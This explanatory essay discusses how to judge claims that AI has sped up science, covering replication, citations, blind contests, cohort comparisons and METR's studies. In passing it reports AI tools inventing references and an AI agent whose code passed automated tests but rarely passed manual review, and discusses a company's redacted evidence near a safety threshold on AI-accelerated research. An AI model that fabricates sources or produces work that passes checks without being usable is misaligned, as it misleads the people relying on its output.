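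Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated a far larger number. They looked for cited titles that matched nothing in several large databases, then subtracted the mismatch rate from before ChatGPT to account for ordinary errors. They estimate that four collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. In PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used, they put the rate at 0.27% of references by August 2025, compared with 0.004% overall in the Lancet audit. The audit's figure is probably lower because it could only check references with a working identifier. A commenter at Retraction Watch estimated that this excluded 23% of references, which are likely to include invented ones.

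Existing checks stop few non-existent references. According to *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually* (Cutts, 2026), arXiv relies on about 300 volunteer moderators, which meant about 135 new papers each in September 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past moderation. They also found that 85.3% of those in biology preprints remained in the journal versions.

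Invented references don't add to any real paper's citation count, so they matter mainly as a sign that authors are citing work they have not looked up. The real references that AI chooses may distort the counts more. When an invented reference named a real scientist, that scientist had on average 68.8% more publications than scientists named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. If AI tools choose a growing share of references, famous scientists will collect more citations for the same work.

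Genuine references can also make a citation count meaningless without fraud. *Paper mill or paper mine?* came from researchers who noticed a sudden surge of citations to their paper on a statistical method for disease data. Most came from formulaic studies of one open database, the Global Burden of Disease, by authors in China. Dzieza (2026) reported this in *AI research papers are getting better*, published in The Verge in May.

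The researchers suspected a paper mill, but after reading 713 of the studies in full and comparing the figures in 180, they concluded that no single mill was responsible. Many of the authors seemed to be working independently with shared tools, possibly including software from a company in Guangzhou that combines AI writing with ready-made analysis code. The researchers could not be sure because more than 99% of the authors had not published their code. The method had not become more valuable when its citations rose sharply.

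One proposed remedy is to count only citations from outside an author's circle. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) offers a free tool that does this. By default, it leaves out citations from the author, the author's co-authors, those co-authors' own co-authors, and colleagues at the same institution. This would exclude citations within a group of friends who cite one another.

But it would count nearly every citation in the Global Burden of Disease case, because those authors did not know the people they cited. A paper mill could likewise sell citations in the papers of customers who have never met. Alam says the scores describe where citations come from and advises against using them to decide on jobs, promotions or funding.

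### Independent uptake

Strangers used that statistical method, so it had independent uptake by a loose definition. But an author who only needs another publication loses little if the method gives a wrong answer, while a manufacturer that changes its production line to use a new material loses a lot if the material fails. Uptake is hard to fake when users lose a lot from errors, because they then have a reason to check whether the result is true.

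By that standard, the crystallographers who build on AlphaFold's predictions are better evidence than its total number of users. Use within the organisation that produced a result should not count either, because an AI company's agents can cite and build on one another's results indefinitely.

Users with a lot at stake can still be wrong for years if they can't see their errors. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. In 1989 a trial found that patients taking either of two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo. The doctors had nothing to gain from the drugs' reputation, but an individual doctor can't tell whether a patient who died would have lived without the drug.

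Uptake is also slow and uneven. A free tool spreads faster than an expensive one of the same quality, and a theorem may go unused for decades. Nobody keeps a general register of uptake, so people usually use citations instead.

### Replicating a random sample

In a replication, other researchers repeat a study, usually with new data, to see whether they get the same result. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, published in Nature, reports the replication results from SCORE, a large project that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2019. The team tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. Most of the replications were large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect of the original size.

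Replications found a statistically significant result in the same direction, the usual criterion for success, for 55.1% of the claims. Counted by paper, the figure was 49.3%. The rate ranged from 42.5% to 63.1% across disciplines. The New York Times (2026) reports that in two earlier projects, 39% of 100 psychology papers and fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments held up.

"Replicated" has no single definition, so people can raise a replication rate by choosing a more lenient one. The SCORE study applied 13 criteria to the same results, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. Anyone comparing two years would have to choose one criterion before seeing the data.

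Unlike other strict measures, a random sample does not have to grow with the literature. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year and 49% of a random sample replicate. Some years later it publishes 2,000, and 40% of a same-sized sample replicate. The estimated number of sound papers has risen 63%, from 490 to 800, while the paper count has risen 100%. The difference is output inflation, and the field can estimate it without testing the other papers. Nobody knows in advance which papers will be sampled, so authors would have to make their papers more replicable in general to raise the estimate.

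Researchers could raise the replication rate by studying safer questions, so a rising rate need not mean more progress. Someone would still have to judge whether the findings matter. The 63% is also only an estimate. The 95% confidence interval around SCORE's 49.3% runs from 43.8% to 54.7%, so a second project of the same size could not reliably detect a change of less than about eight percentage points.

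New data are essential because rerunning the same code on the same data reproduces any mistake in the analysis. Torres describes an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The auditors could computationally reproduce the results of 85% of the articles, yet 26 had substantive coding errors.

The main drawbacks of replication are the labor and time it takes. SCORE took seven years to produce these results and involved 865 researchers, who also did other work on a larger set of 3,900 papers. In 2025, journals took under three days to publish as many papers on the nine overused health datasets as SCORE replicated in total. The cancer biology project planned to repeat 193 experiments and completed 50.

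The papers SCORE tested were 8 to 17 years old when its results came out. All of them predate ChatGPT, so the 49.3% is a useful baseline for the years before AI but doesn't show how today's papers would fare.

### Blind prediction contests

CASP, a contest to predict protein shapes, has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and submit their predictions by a deadline. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made which prediction.

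In a blind contest to predict protein structures, a company can't look up the answers, train its model on them or pick the easy proteins. AlphaFold's median score in the 2020 contest was 92.4 out of 100, and other biologists took the result seriously at once, although its developer, Google DeepMind, had a strong interest in a high score. A company that reports its own score on a public benchmark can choose which benchmark to report, and its training data may have included the answers.

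Selective reporting is still possible if a team enters many times and advertises its best attempt. CASP allows each team up to five predictions per protein but asks it to mark the one it trusts most. Scores also stop being informative near the top of the scale, so the organisers must keep adding harder tasks, such as predicting how several proteins fit together.

A contest measures how good a tool is, which is only part of progress. Showing that laboratories were using AlphaFold well took separate evidence. A contest also needs questions with definite answers that somebody has found but not revealed, and in biology, laboratories have to produce those answers. Other fields could create such answers too. For instance, teams could predict which findings will replicate before a replication project finishes. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings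 on Research Credibility* (2026), SCORE also studied how well people and machines can predict this.

### Laboratory confirmation

An honestly reported experiment costs much more to produce than a prediction, since somebody has to buy materials and run the equipment. But the laboratory that did the work often also judges the outcome, as the A-Lab did. The number of confirmed results is much harder to inflate if another laboratory repeats the work, or at least interprets the raw measurements.

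The count of confirmed results also has a ceiling:

confirmed results = number of tests × share of tests that succeed

When a field's laboratories are full, the number of tests is fixed, and AI can raise the number of successes only by improving the choice of what to test. How much that can help depends on how often tests succeed now. Di Gianluca and colleagues confirmed 3 new compounds in 34 attempts, so perfect predictions could have raised their total at most elevenfold. Gautier and colleagues made 15 of the 16 they tried, so perfect predictions would have added only one.

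A flat count of confirmed results therefore may not mean that progress has stalled. In the earlier worked example, the count stayed flat despite real gains when AI's ideas were as good as the old ones.

Knowing how many tests the field ran, how many succeeded, and how many candidates are still waiting would also help to distinguish a shortage of laboratory capacity from a lack of progress. If the success rate holds steady while the queue grows, true candidates are probably accumulating untested, but if the rate falls, most of the queue may be false candidates. Laboratories seldom publish their failed attempts, so these numbers are usually unavailable.

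### Final outcomes

Approved treatments and death rates are the hardest to inflate. A company that wants approval for a useless drug has to get it through trials in hundreds or thousands of patients and then past a regulator. Approvals can still increase without more progress. Regulators sometimes approve a drug because it improves a measurement such as tumour size, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Counting approvals also gives the tenth drug of a familiar type the same weight as the first treatment for a disease.

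Approvals are also too few to show a modest improvement quickly. The FDA approves around 50 new drugs in a typical year. If approvals arrived at random at that average rate, the count would often change by 10 or more from one year to the next, and a jump from 50 to 65 could easily be chance. Establishing a 30% improvement would take several years of higher approvals, and the drugs responsible would have entered trials long before.

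Death rates reflect treatments that fail as well as those that work, so announcing discoveries can't make progress look faster. But they also depend on smoking, screening and access to doctors. If AI increased the yearly fall in the cancer death rate from 2% to 3%, the rate after five years would be about 5% lower than without AI. Registries could detect that difference, but researchers would struggle to show that AI had caused it.

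### Judging fewer papers and checking more of them

Most decisions about scientists can't wait for outcomes, so reformers have looked for better ways to use papers. Barnett and Spick want funders to consider a researcher's best five papers and wider influence, and to ignore the total number of papers. They also want to end publication requirements for students who don't need a paper, and want universities to withdraw from league tables. The aim is to reduce demand for papers that exist only to be counted. Vincent Larivière, who studies scientific publishing, told Dzieza that we need more science but questioned whether we need more papers. He said that counting publications draws researchers towards small problems that are sure to yield a paper.

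Under a five-paper rule, a researcher who writes many papers still has some advantage, because they have more to choose from. By the formula Lawford uses for submission caps, the best five of ten papers have an average value of 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best five of a hundred average 0.97. Writing ten times as many papers therefore increases a researcher's credit by a third, whereas a simple count would increase it tenfold.

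The rule works only if the panel reads the papers. If it judges them by citations or journal names instead, researchers will choose the papers that score best on those, and the old problems will return. A panel with 200 applicants would have 1,000 papers to read, so it would be strongly tempted to take this shortcut.

AI could help with the reading, and the people proposing this disagree about what it should do. You and colleagues, who want AI to audit papers, argue that it should not predict the scores that human reviewers would give. Their model shows why. Let *q* be the chance that somebody properly checks a paper, and let *r* be the size of reviewers' errors on unchecked papers relative to the real differences in quality, both measured as variances. The correlation between a paper's score and its true value is then:

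1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − *q*)² × *r*)

With *r* = 4, the correlation is 0.55 if reviewers properly check a quarter of papers and 0.71 if they check half. An AI that predicted human scores perfectly would leave *q* unchanged, so its scores would take less work to produce but be no closer to the truth. The model assumes that proper checks are always right, but AI checks are not. You et al. also mention an AI assistant that NeurIPS tried in 2024 to help authors complete a checklist. It improved compliance, but authors could satisfy it with made-up justifications.

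A more cautious proposal would use AI to check human reviews. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) recommends starting with tools that examine whether a review has evidence for its claims, whether its score fits its reasoning, and what it leaves out. Human reviewers and chairs would still make the decisions.

In mathematics, AI checking already seems to be improving papers. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich gives results from searches for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers. Among 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had an error that undermined a central claim. Among 137 papers from August and September, two (1.46%) did, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate. The share with no counterexample rose from 36% to 61%. Gehrunger says many colleagues now run their drafts through an AI model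 before posting them.

A counterexample exposes a real error, so fixing that error improves the paper. But if authors and auditors use similar models, authors will remove only the errors those models can find, so the measured error rate will fall faster than the true one. Auditors could guard against this by planting errors of their own or by having specialists read a small random sample of papers.

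Other people also have to be able to repeat the check. In autumn 2026 an anonymous author had two AI agents redo analyses by the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, had a third agent check the results, and posted a list of alleged errors. Kelkar (2026) notes in *The future of replications and peer review in the age of AI* that the author released no code or data. The economist Tyler Cowen publicised the post shortly before the US midterm elections, and Zucman called it a hit job. Without the code, outsiders couldn't tell whether the errors were in the economists' work or in the agents'.

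The table applies the five tests to each measure. Replicating a random sample does best overall because it is hard to game and needs little extra capacity as the number of papers grows, but its results arrive years late.

| Measure | Cost of a false unit | Who judges | Is the judge independent? | Time | Does limited capacity hold it down? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing peer review | Very low | Two or three reviewers, sometimes with AI | Partly, since they rely on the author's account | Weeks to months | Yes, reviewers are scarce |
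| Citations | Almost nothing | Anyone who writes a later paper | Often not, and strangers may cite without reading | A year or more | Hardly |
| Independent uptake | High if users pay for errors | Users | Yes, by definition | Months to decades | Somewhat, by users' attention |
| Replication of a random sample | High, because the result must survive new data | A replication team | Yes | Years | Little, since the sample can stay the same size |
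| Blind prediction contests | High | Assessors with hidden answers | Yes | Months | Yes, laboratories must supply the answers |
| Laboratory confirmation | Moderate | Often the laboratory that did the work | Only if others repeat or reinterpret it | Days to years | Strongly |
| Approved treatments and death rates | Very high | Regulators and public registries | Yes | Years to decades | Strongly, by trials and patients |

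## How could a claim that AI has sped up science be accepted too early, or rejected too early?

The measures that are hardest to inflate, such as replication rates and death rates, become available only years after the research. Funders set budgets every year and AI companies announce results every few weeks, so hardly anyone waits for these measures, and people judge by outputs that nobody has finished testing. Premature confirmation is accepting that science has sped up before anyone has tested the outputs counted. People can also reject the claim prematurely, by treating a shortage of tested results as proof of failure before there has been time to test many.

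People can accept a claim that AI has sped up science too early without anyone being dishonest. They may count outputs as soon as they are produced, or compare this year's candidates with the validated findings of earlier years. If a field validates 30% of its candidates, this comparison makes a year in which nothing changed look 3.3 times as productive as earlier years, and the lower the validation rate, the bigger the apparent speed-up. The "800 years" claim for GNoME's crystals rested on a similar comparison, between a lightly filtered count and a heavily filtered one.

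People also trust their own sense of speed. A researcher can see how quickly a draft appeared, but not how long the same paper would have taken without AI. Someone claiming a speedup who picks the measure after seeing the numbers will pick a flattering one. If a field has 20 independent measures, and each jumps by chance one year in twenty, at least one will jump in about 64% of years.

### Following a cohort

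A cohort is all the candidates a field produces in the same year, followed together as people test them. Suppose a field produces 1,000 candidates in 2020 and finishes testing them in 2026, with 300 validated. In 2026, with AI, it produces 10,000. It will eventually validate 500 of these, 50 of them within a year.

In 2027, comparing candidates suggests a tenfold gain, while comparing validated findings to date suggests a collapse from 300 to 50. But the 2020 cohort also started slowly. If a tenth of its 300 validated findings came within a year, it had only 30 at the same age, and the newer cohort's 50 is about 1.7 times that. This matches the true gain, since the newer cohort will eventually have 500 validated findings to the 2020 cohort's 300.

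The comparison at equal ages works only if the field tests both cohorts at the same pace. In general,

apparent gain at age *t* = (*N*₂ ÷ *N*₁) × (*F*₂(*t*) ÷ *F*₁(*t*))

*N* is the number of findings a cohort eventually yields, and *F*(*t*) is the share of them that the field has validated by age *t*. Subscripts 1 and 2 mark the old and new cohorts. The first ratio is the true gain, and the second is a distortion that disappears only when the two shares are equal.

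The table shows how large the distortion can get if the field validated 10% of the 2020 cohort's eventual findings within one year, 25% within two, 70% within four and all of them within six. The figures in brackets compare the 2026 cohort with the 2020 cohort at the same age.

| Age | 2020 cohort | 2026 cohort, same pace | 2026 cohort, tested twice as fast | 2026 cohort, tested half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
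| 1 year | 30 | 50 (1.7×) | 125 (4.2×) | 20 (0.7×) |
| 2 years | 75 | 125 (1.7×) | 350 (4.7×) | 50 (0.7×) |
| 4 years | 210 | 350 (1.7×) | 500 (2.4×) | 125 (0.6×) |
| 6 years | 300 | 500 (1.7×) | 500 (1.7×) | 225 (0.8×) |

If AI also doubles the speed of testing, the gain appears to be 4.7 times after two years and falls to its true size only after six years. Faster testing is valuable because patients get a good drug sooner, but it only produces the same findings earlier.

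Testing could also slow down, because ten times as many candidates compete for the same laboratories. A real gain would then look like a loss for at least six years. This distortion seems more likely in most laboratory sciences. In mathematics, where AI now does much of the checking, testing has sped up.

An apparent gain that changes as the cohorts age suggests that the paces differ. A steady gain is only weak evidence that they match, since the gain in the last column barely changes for four years. It is safer to record when each candidate entered the queue and when its test began and ended.

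AI may have caused little of even the true gain of 1.7 times. The number of papers outside computer science was growing by about 8% a year before the new agents arrived. If the field's validated findings had been growing at that rate too, the 2026 cohort would have yielded about 476 of them without AI, and AI would account for only the remaining 24.

A total's growth can also speed up when none of its parts is growing faster than before. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from AI companies' revenue. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. The same can happen with counts of papers. Suppose one field publishes 90 papers and grows by a steady 5% a year,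 while another publishes 10 and grows by a steady 50%. Their combined growth rises from 9.5% in the first year to 23% in the sixth.

### The materials laboratory

A preprint from late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, seemed to avoid most of these problems. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT, described the research laboratory of a large US company that he did not name. According to Toner-Rodgers (2024), the company gave 1,018 scientists an AI tool that proposed recipes for new materials, introducing it in three waves from May 2022 and assigning teams to the waves at random. This let him compare scientists who had the tool with those still waiting for it.

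He also looked beyond the number of candidates, reporting that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patent applications and, some months later, built 17% more product prototypes. Allowing for costs, he found that research became 13% to 15% more efficient. He reported that the best scientists gained most because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, while others wasted effort on false positives. The effect shrank from one stage to the next, as we would expect if weak candidates drop out along the way, which probably made the results more believable.

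The preprint spread quickly. The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic, among others, covered it, according to the news site Futurism. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* adds The Economist, and says the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress referred to it. Two leading MIT economists praised it. Toner-Rodgers had submitted it to The Quarterly Journal of Economics, but no journal had published it.

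On 16 May 2025, MIT said in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" in Toner-Rodgers's preprint, or in the truth of the research. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists whom Toner-Rodgers had thanked in a footnote, had taken their concerns to the university, which held a confidential review. The two economists went public because the preprint was already influencing projections of AI's effect on science. arXiv removed the preprint over the validity of its data and incomplete ethics-board requirements, according to an editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode about the study. Student privacy law prevents MIT from disclosing what its review found.

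As described, the study's design was better than that of almost any other study of AI in research. Random assignment guards against misleading comparisons within a dataset, but it can't show that the data are sound. To check that, someone other than the author must be able to examine the records or question the company. People at the university who knew the author raised the doubts, and the university acted partly because the preprint was so prominent. An obscure study with the same faults might still be in circulation.

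MIT's statement is a reason to stop counting the study as evidence, but it is not evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. Someone who expected a modest benefit before reading the preprint should go back to that expectation.

### Developers who felt faster

The best evidence on how well people judge whether AI speeds up their work comes from a trial by METR (2025), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Sixteen experienced software developers worked through 246 real tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Beforehand, the developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards the developers still estimated that AI had cut their time by about 20%.

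A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 with it, but the developers thought it had taken about 80. Their error was about twice the size of the actual slowdown, so a survey of the same people would have found a speed-up of about 20%. One plausible reason is that working with AI takes less effort, which people mistake for taking less time.

METR also gave an AI agent a few similar tasks. Its code often passed every automated test but very rarely passed a manual review, so counting the tasks that passed the tests would have overstated how much usable work the agent did.

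METR described the trial as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. In February, METR (2026) reported signs of a real speed-up with newer tools, but the experiment had become harder to run because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Developers who drop out for that reason probably gain the most from AI, so a trial without them would understate the benefit.

METR had found that the length of task AI models can complete, measured in human working time, doubled about every four months. At that pace, it grew roughly 30-fold between early 2025 and late 2026. Anyone who cites the 19% slowdown to reject a speed-up from today's tools is relying on evidence about tools that few developers still use.

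METR remains wary of surveys. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the sample size and to the questions' coarseness and framing, and cited its own research on how badly people answer such questions.

Counting code avoids the problem of faulty impressions but brings back the older problem of working out what a count measures. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, agrees that eight times the code is not eight times the research, but calculates from standard economic models that the increase implies researchers' output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before. If AI uses twice as many lines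 for the same job, eight times the code represents only four times the work.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure a speed-up from inside an AI company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

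METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining scores on many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. An index like this has no natural unit, so "twice as fast" depends partly on how its designers spaced the scores.

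METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, though it calls this estimate substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have moved at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

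Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative. The evaluators also say that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. As in the materials study, readers have to trust someone's account of data they cannot see. But METR is not the claimant, and it disclosed how much was missing.

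Some coverage of the finding left out its caveats. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning that the finding was limited to well-specified tasks. In a widely read newsletter post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the acceleration "has been obviously happening". He said a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without people, less than a year away, though he allowed that the estimates could be wrong.

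When an estimate of how much AI has sped up research is close to a cut-off, a claim that the cut-off has or hasn't been crossed can be accepted too early. Anthropic's safety policy, for example, has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed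 the threshold. The data were too uncertain to show whether the figure was above or below two.

On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company says it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", not on what it had observed from current ones. In documentation dated the day before, Anthropic said that it did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true.

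It makes sense for a safety rule to rely on expectations, because a company that waited for proof of a dangerous acceleration might get it too late. But the filing records a forecast, which is not enough evidence to conclude that AI has already doubled the pace of research. Readers who cite it as evidence of that are accepting the claim too early.

### Tasks with and without an answer key

Anthropic's acceleration is in AI research, and METR measured it on tasks with clear answers. Whether it carries over to the rest of science depends on how much scientific work has clear answers too. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote when they had the agents attempt open-ended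 research. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

In its latest tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its researchers judged none of the evaluations useful, according to an MIT Technology Review report summarised in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but their progress on tasks with checkable answers was still exponential.

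AI tends to improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to score, because developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success and is easiest where a computer can recognise success automatically. An index built from such tasks will overstate the speed-up in sciences that depend on judgement and experiments. A poor result on an open-ended test, meanwhile, is weak evidence about how much AI has sped up mathematics.

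The same AI could speed up one field much more than another, depending on how much of each field's research is checkable. Suppose AI does the checkable part ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If that part takes up 40% of the time, a project that took 100 days now takes 64, a speed-up of 1.6 times. If it takes up 90%, the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of more than five times.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models should complete 80% of the time, extrapolated from benchmarks, with what OpenAI and Google report from their own staff's work. The extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The companies' figures may be too low, because employees probably hand over harder work as the models get better, but that can't explain all of a gap this large.

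Narayanan has argued that productivity gains are obvious at once, while true progress becomes clear only in retrospect. If he is right, rejecting a speed-up early is as risky as accepting one early. Some results can be checked quickly, however. The Lean community needed one day to establish that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct, though its importance to other mathematicians will take years to judge.

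### Forecasts that were too low

Over the past two years, people who doubted AI progress have often been wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Someone who read the leaders' "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have done well.

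The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was solved in November 2026. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict rapid progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

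AI's benchmark scores also rose faster than expected. Todd predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems with checkable answers. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had not expected it to reach 97% until 2030.

Todd gives two main reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that had begun in 2024 would last, so he put his forecasts about halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also tended to project benchmark scores by adding points when they were doubling. After a rise from 2% to 4%, he would expect 10% to lead to 12%, but the same trend would lead to 20%. Slow early gains on a hard benchmark can therefore look like failure shortly before scores rise quickly.

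Some forecasters came closer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, but fairly close on most of the other benchmarks.

Todd's review is weaker evidence about science as a whole than about AI. Most of the forecasts he scores concern benchmarks, company revenue and mathematics, where results can be checked quickly. He and most other forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. People who doubted in 2025 that AI would prove famous theorems have already been shown wrong, but its failure to lower cancer death rates by 2026 is little evidence about whether it will have done so by 2036.

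False claims can also lead people to reject later ones too early. Anyone who concluded from OpenAI's false Erdős announcement in October 2025 that AI could not do original mathematics had to change their mind within months. A false claim is evidence of how well the claimant checked the result, but much weaker evidence of what the next model can do.

### What to fix in advance

A claimant can avoid most of these errors by writing down five things before counting anything. Suppose a company wants to claim that its AI tool has raised a field's yield of valid findings. It should first name the measure and define one unit, for example a compound that a second laboratory has made and that no catalogue already contains. If it expects to report several measures, it should list them all, then publish them all, including those that did not change.

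A claim that AI has sped up science also needs a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. The best baseline comes from assigning the tool at random, as METR did with developers' tasks. Where the tool is already widely used, the claimant can extend the earlier trend, but has to choose its shape in advance. To test whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI fitted several curves to past data and compared how well each predicted data not used to fit it. Three of four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. This method is harder to manipulate than drawing a line through points chosen to suit the claim. The baseline should also account for effort, since a field that doubled its staff should find more even without AI.

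The waiting time should be based on the field's own history. In the cohort example, the field had validated only 70% of its eventual findings after four years, so a claimant who promised a final answer in two would be promising too much. The wait is much longer for major discoveries. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an analysis by Matt Clancy, which found that 90% of the discoveries awarded Nobel Prizes in 1970 had been published in the previous 20 years, compared with only 50% in 2015. A drop in prizes for the work of the 2020s would therefore mean little before the 2040s. A doubter should accept the same date as the claimant and not reject the claim before then. The century-in-a-decade forecasts would be easier to debate if both sides had named a year for judging them.

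A random audit can shorten the wait when the delay comes mainly from a queue for testing. The claimant hands over the full list of candidates, and someone else draws a sample and tests it at once. Of the 10,000 candidates in the 2026 cohort, 5% will turn out to be valid. In a sample of 200, about ten should pass, which would put the total between roughly 250 and 900. That range includes the 2020 total of 300, so the audit could not show a gain. In a sample of 500, about 25 should pass, and the range would be roughly 330 to 730, enough to show that the yield had risen. An audit can't speed up the tests themselves, so if each is a five-year trial, the answer still takes five years.

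The last thing to settle is who judges the claim. The judge should not gain from the answer and should see the raw records, including failures. Toner-Rodgers's readers had no such judge. Anthropic's judge was METR, but under terms that let the company decide what the public could see. METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. A claimant could reduce that pressure by agreeing with the judge, before anyone knows the results, which evidence the judge may publish and which it may only describe.
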